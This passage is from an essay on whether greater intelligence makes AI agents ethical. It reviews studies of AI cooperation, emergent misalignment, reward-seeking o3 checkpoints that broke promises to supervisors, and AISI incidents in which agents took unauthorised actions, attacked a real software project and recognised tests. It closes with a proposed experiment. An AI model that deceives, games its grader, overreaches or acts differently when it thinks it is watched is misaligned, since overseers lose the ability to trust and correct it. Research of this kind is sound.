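In one comparison, Anthropic's large models cooperated about 70% of the time and its small ones about 40%, which supports the argument that models behave better as they become more capable. However, the large models faced only opponents with fixed strategies, once per game, while the small ones also played against other AI models. Anthropic's models usually copy their opponent's last move, so those that faced more opponents who cheated would have cooperated less.

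The instructions told the models that there would be ten rounds, so they had nothing to lose by cheating in the tenth. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to the ninth round and never in the tenth, so it clearly knew how to cooperate but stopped once it had nothing more to gain. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth round, compared with 10 to 20% for people in similar experiments. Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, or it may not have reasoned about the end of the game; Affonso's data don't show which.

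### Helping when it costs nothing

An agent may fail to help because it is unable to or because it is unwilling to. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative*, designed an experiment to separate the two. They gave each of ten copies of a model tasks that required information held by the other copies. Sending information cost nothing, and they told every agent to maximise the group's total revenue.

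In one condition, the system automatically asked for the information each agent needed, so the agents mainly had to share it. In another, the system automatically shared the information, so the agents mainly had to ask for the right pieces and finish the work. The table shows completed tasks as a percentage of the number that perfect cooperation would achieve.

| Model | Normal conditions | System does the asking | System does the sharing |
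|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |

OpenAI's o3 could do the work almost perfectly when given the information, but it did very badly when it had to share it. The less capable o3-mini did about three times as well as o3 in normal conditions. Across eight models, the correlation between general capability and group performance was only 0.16, though eight models are too few to rule out a moderate link.

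The researchers had clearly told these agents to maximise the group's score, and the agents had nothing to gain by refusing to help. A bonus for each piece of information shared made the unwilling models much more cooperative, which suggests they were responding to their own score despite their instructions. By contrast, in Ponti and Rodriguez-Lara's experiment, people who reasoned carefully gave *more* when giving was free.

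The AI Security Institute found a more serious gap between what a model judged harmful and what it did. In August 2026, Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents in one of the institute's evaluations had taken unauthorised actions on the internet. The institute later recreated an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the institute reported that the model often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. But telling the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test didn't make it attack less often.

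This is hard to reconcile with the third premise, that an agent which identifies the ethical action takes it. The model could answer a moral question correctly and still act against that answer while pursuing a task. A defender of the premise could reply that the model may not have believed the target was real, in which case its mistake was factual. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also remarked more often that someone was testing them, so their better conduct could reflect better values or a better ability to recognise a test.

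### Changing a model's values without changing its intelligence

It can be surprisingly easy to change a model's conduct while leaving its abilities largely intact, which suggests that capability doesn't determine conduct. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote computer code with security flaws and didn't warn the user. The examples contained no discussion of ethics. Yet when the researchers asked the model a set of unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, about 20% of its answers were harmful or hostile, compared with none of the original model's.

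The flawed code alone did not cause this. A model stayed normal when it was trained on a second version of the examples, in which users asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on security. It seems to have mattered whether the assistant in the examples was betraying someone. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang et al., 2025) found that a few hundred examples of good behaviour could largely reverse the damage. According to InternetUA, Anthropic researchers found in August 2026 that models which learned to cheat in training later misbehaved in more serious ways too.

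A model's good and bad habits seem to be connected, so teaching it one good habit might bring others with it, which might encourage a defender of the argument. Kutasov and colleagues (2026) found something like this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. They trained older Claude models to give people good advice about ethical dilemmas. After this training, a model's misbehaviour in fictional dilemmas of its own fell to about zero. Training on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow. Training on dilemmas like those in the test improved the model's score on that test but not its results in separate audits.

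In this experiment, practice in thinking about other people's dilemmas changed how the model acted in its own, which counts against the idea that a machine's understanding of ethics must be irrelevant to what it does. But the researchers achieved this by selecting good advice and training the model to produce it, not by making the model better at prediction. Betley and colleagues' results suggest that training on advice for swindlers could have changed its conduct just as much for the worse. So the experiment is better evidence that values need their own training than that they come with capability. It is also evidence that teaching the reasons for good conduct works better than drilling the right answers.

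### Training for capability alone

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) comes closer to testing capability without safety training. It studies versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a period of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and an automatic grader scores the results. This training was meant only to make the model more capable.

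A model whose goal is to do what its developers intend and a model whose only goal is a high score will usually behave the same way, because the grader usually rewards what the developers intend. To tell the two apart, the researchers made two copies of each saved version of the model and trained them on thousands of invented documents. The documents taught one copy that the grader rewarded finishing tasks by any means while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and taught the other copy the opposite. The researchers then gave both copies a programming task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

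| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version responded about five times as strongly to its beliefs about the grader. When it believed the grader rewarded honesty, its rate of broken promises fell from 24% to 9%, so training for capability would have seemed to make it more honest if someone had tested only that condition. In the other condition, the same training more than doubled the rate. The corrupt dam keeper likewise behaves exactly like the loyal one until their interests diverge.

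Low cheating rates are hard to interpret because a model that cheats in 0.8% of runs may care about doing honest work, or it may have learned that testers look for cheating. Højmark and colleagues found that some models recognised the experiment as a test and chose what they thought the testers wanted.

This evidence comes mostly from one training run and from programming tasks, and the trend was stronger on some tasks than on others. Because reinforcement learning rewards a model for getting high scores, it may also have given o3 the goal of getting them while making it more capable. The results therefore show that a model can become more capable without becoming more honest, but they don't show how greater intelligence would affect a model whose goals stayed the same.

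### Does morality emerge from having goals?

Some critics of the orthogonality thesis argued in 2026 that moral reasoning emerges in any agent that pursues a goal, because the agent must rank its options as better or worse and decide which risks are justified. For example, a machine devoted to making paperclips might have to decide whether a plan that would probably double its output is worth the risk of ending production for ever.

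A machine that compares plans by their expected number of paperclips is making a judgement about value, but not a moral one in the sense the argument needs, because it doesn't consider anyone the plans would hurt. Critics who make this argument can also accept that the machine's final goal remains arbitrary, in which case their argument doesn't refute the orthogonality thesis.

A more promising version of the argument concerns agents with many goals. People constantly weigh one concern against another, as when a hungry parent shares food with a child, and human morality may have developed partly from such conflicts. An AI system with a thousand goals might likewise hesitate before taking drastic action, because almost any such action would damage some of them. If it had to compare every combination of goals it could satisfy, it would have 2^1000, or about 10^301, to consider.

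Capable agents, like chess programs, don't compare every possibility. More importantly, having many goals protects people only if some of those goals concern people. A government can carefully balance jobs, energy, farming and national pride and still flood a valley whose inhabitants it doesn't consider.

A different criticism is based on how engineers train agents. In a complicated game such as Minecraft, an agent rewarded only for winning may never learn to win, because it almost never receives the reward. Rewarding it for exploring and gathering resources can work better. So with a given training method, agents with some goals may become more capable than agents with others. This is a good reason to doubt that intelligence and goals will be unrelated in the agents people build. But the goals that help in this example are exploring and gathering resources, neither of which is a form of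 kindness.

### An experiment that would separate capability from safety training

Researchers could test the argument more directly by varying a model's intelligence and its values independently:

1. Train a series of models of increasing size on the same text.
2. Make three copies of each. Give one copy no further training in values, train another to care about everyone affected by its actions, and train the third to serve one person at everyone else's expense.
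3. Measure how well each model predicts the effects of its actions on other people.
4. Put the models in simulated situations where good conduct earns no reward and nothing suggests that anyone is testing them.
5. Within each group, compare how much harm the more and less capable models cause.

If intelligence makes agents ethical, harm should fall as capability rises in all three groups. This trend should differ between groups if intelligence only helps agents achieve the goals they already have.

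| Training in values | Harm as capability rises, if intelligence makes agents ethical | Harm as capability rises, if intelligence only serves existing goals |
|---|---|---|
| None | Falls | Could rise or fall |
| To care about everyone affected | Falls | Falls |
| To serve one person at others' expense | Falls | Rises |

Results from the models trained to care can't show which of the two views is right, since both predict that harm will fall. Most evidence about released AI models has this weakness, because their developers have already trained them to behave well. The models trained to serve one person provide the clearest test. The third premise would have strong support if the most capable of them began to spare the people they were supposed to exploit, and did so because they cared about those people and not because they had misunderstood their goal.

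The experiment would be difficult to run well. The models with no training in values would still have learned from human writing, which is full of moral opinions, so any decency they showed might come from those opinions and not from intelligence. Researchers could check this by, for example, removing most discussions of right and wrong from the text, but they could hardly remove every trace of how people treat one another. Larger models might also learn more from the same amount of training in values, which could make them behave better or worse depending on what the researchers taught. The most capable models might also recognise that they were in a simulation.

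Building a highly capable model whose goal is to exploit people would also be dangerous. Researchers could safely include models with that goal only if they were small and isolated from the outside world, but any moral change that requires great intelligence might not appear in models that small.
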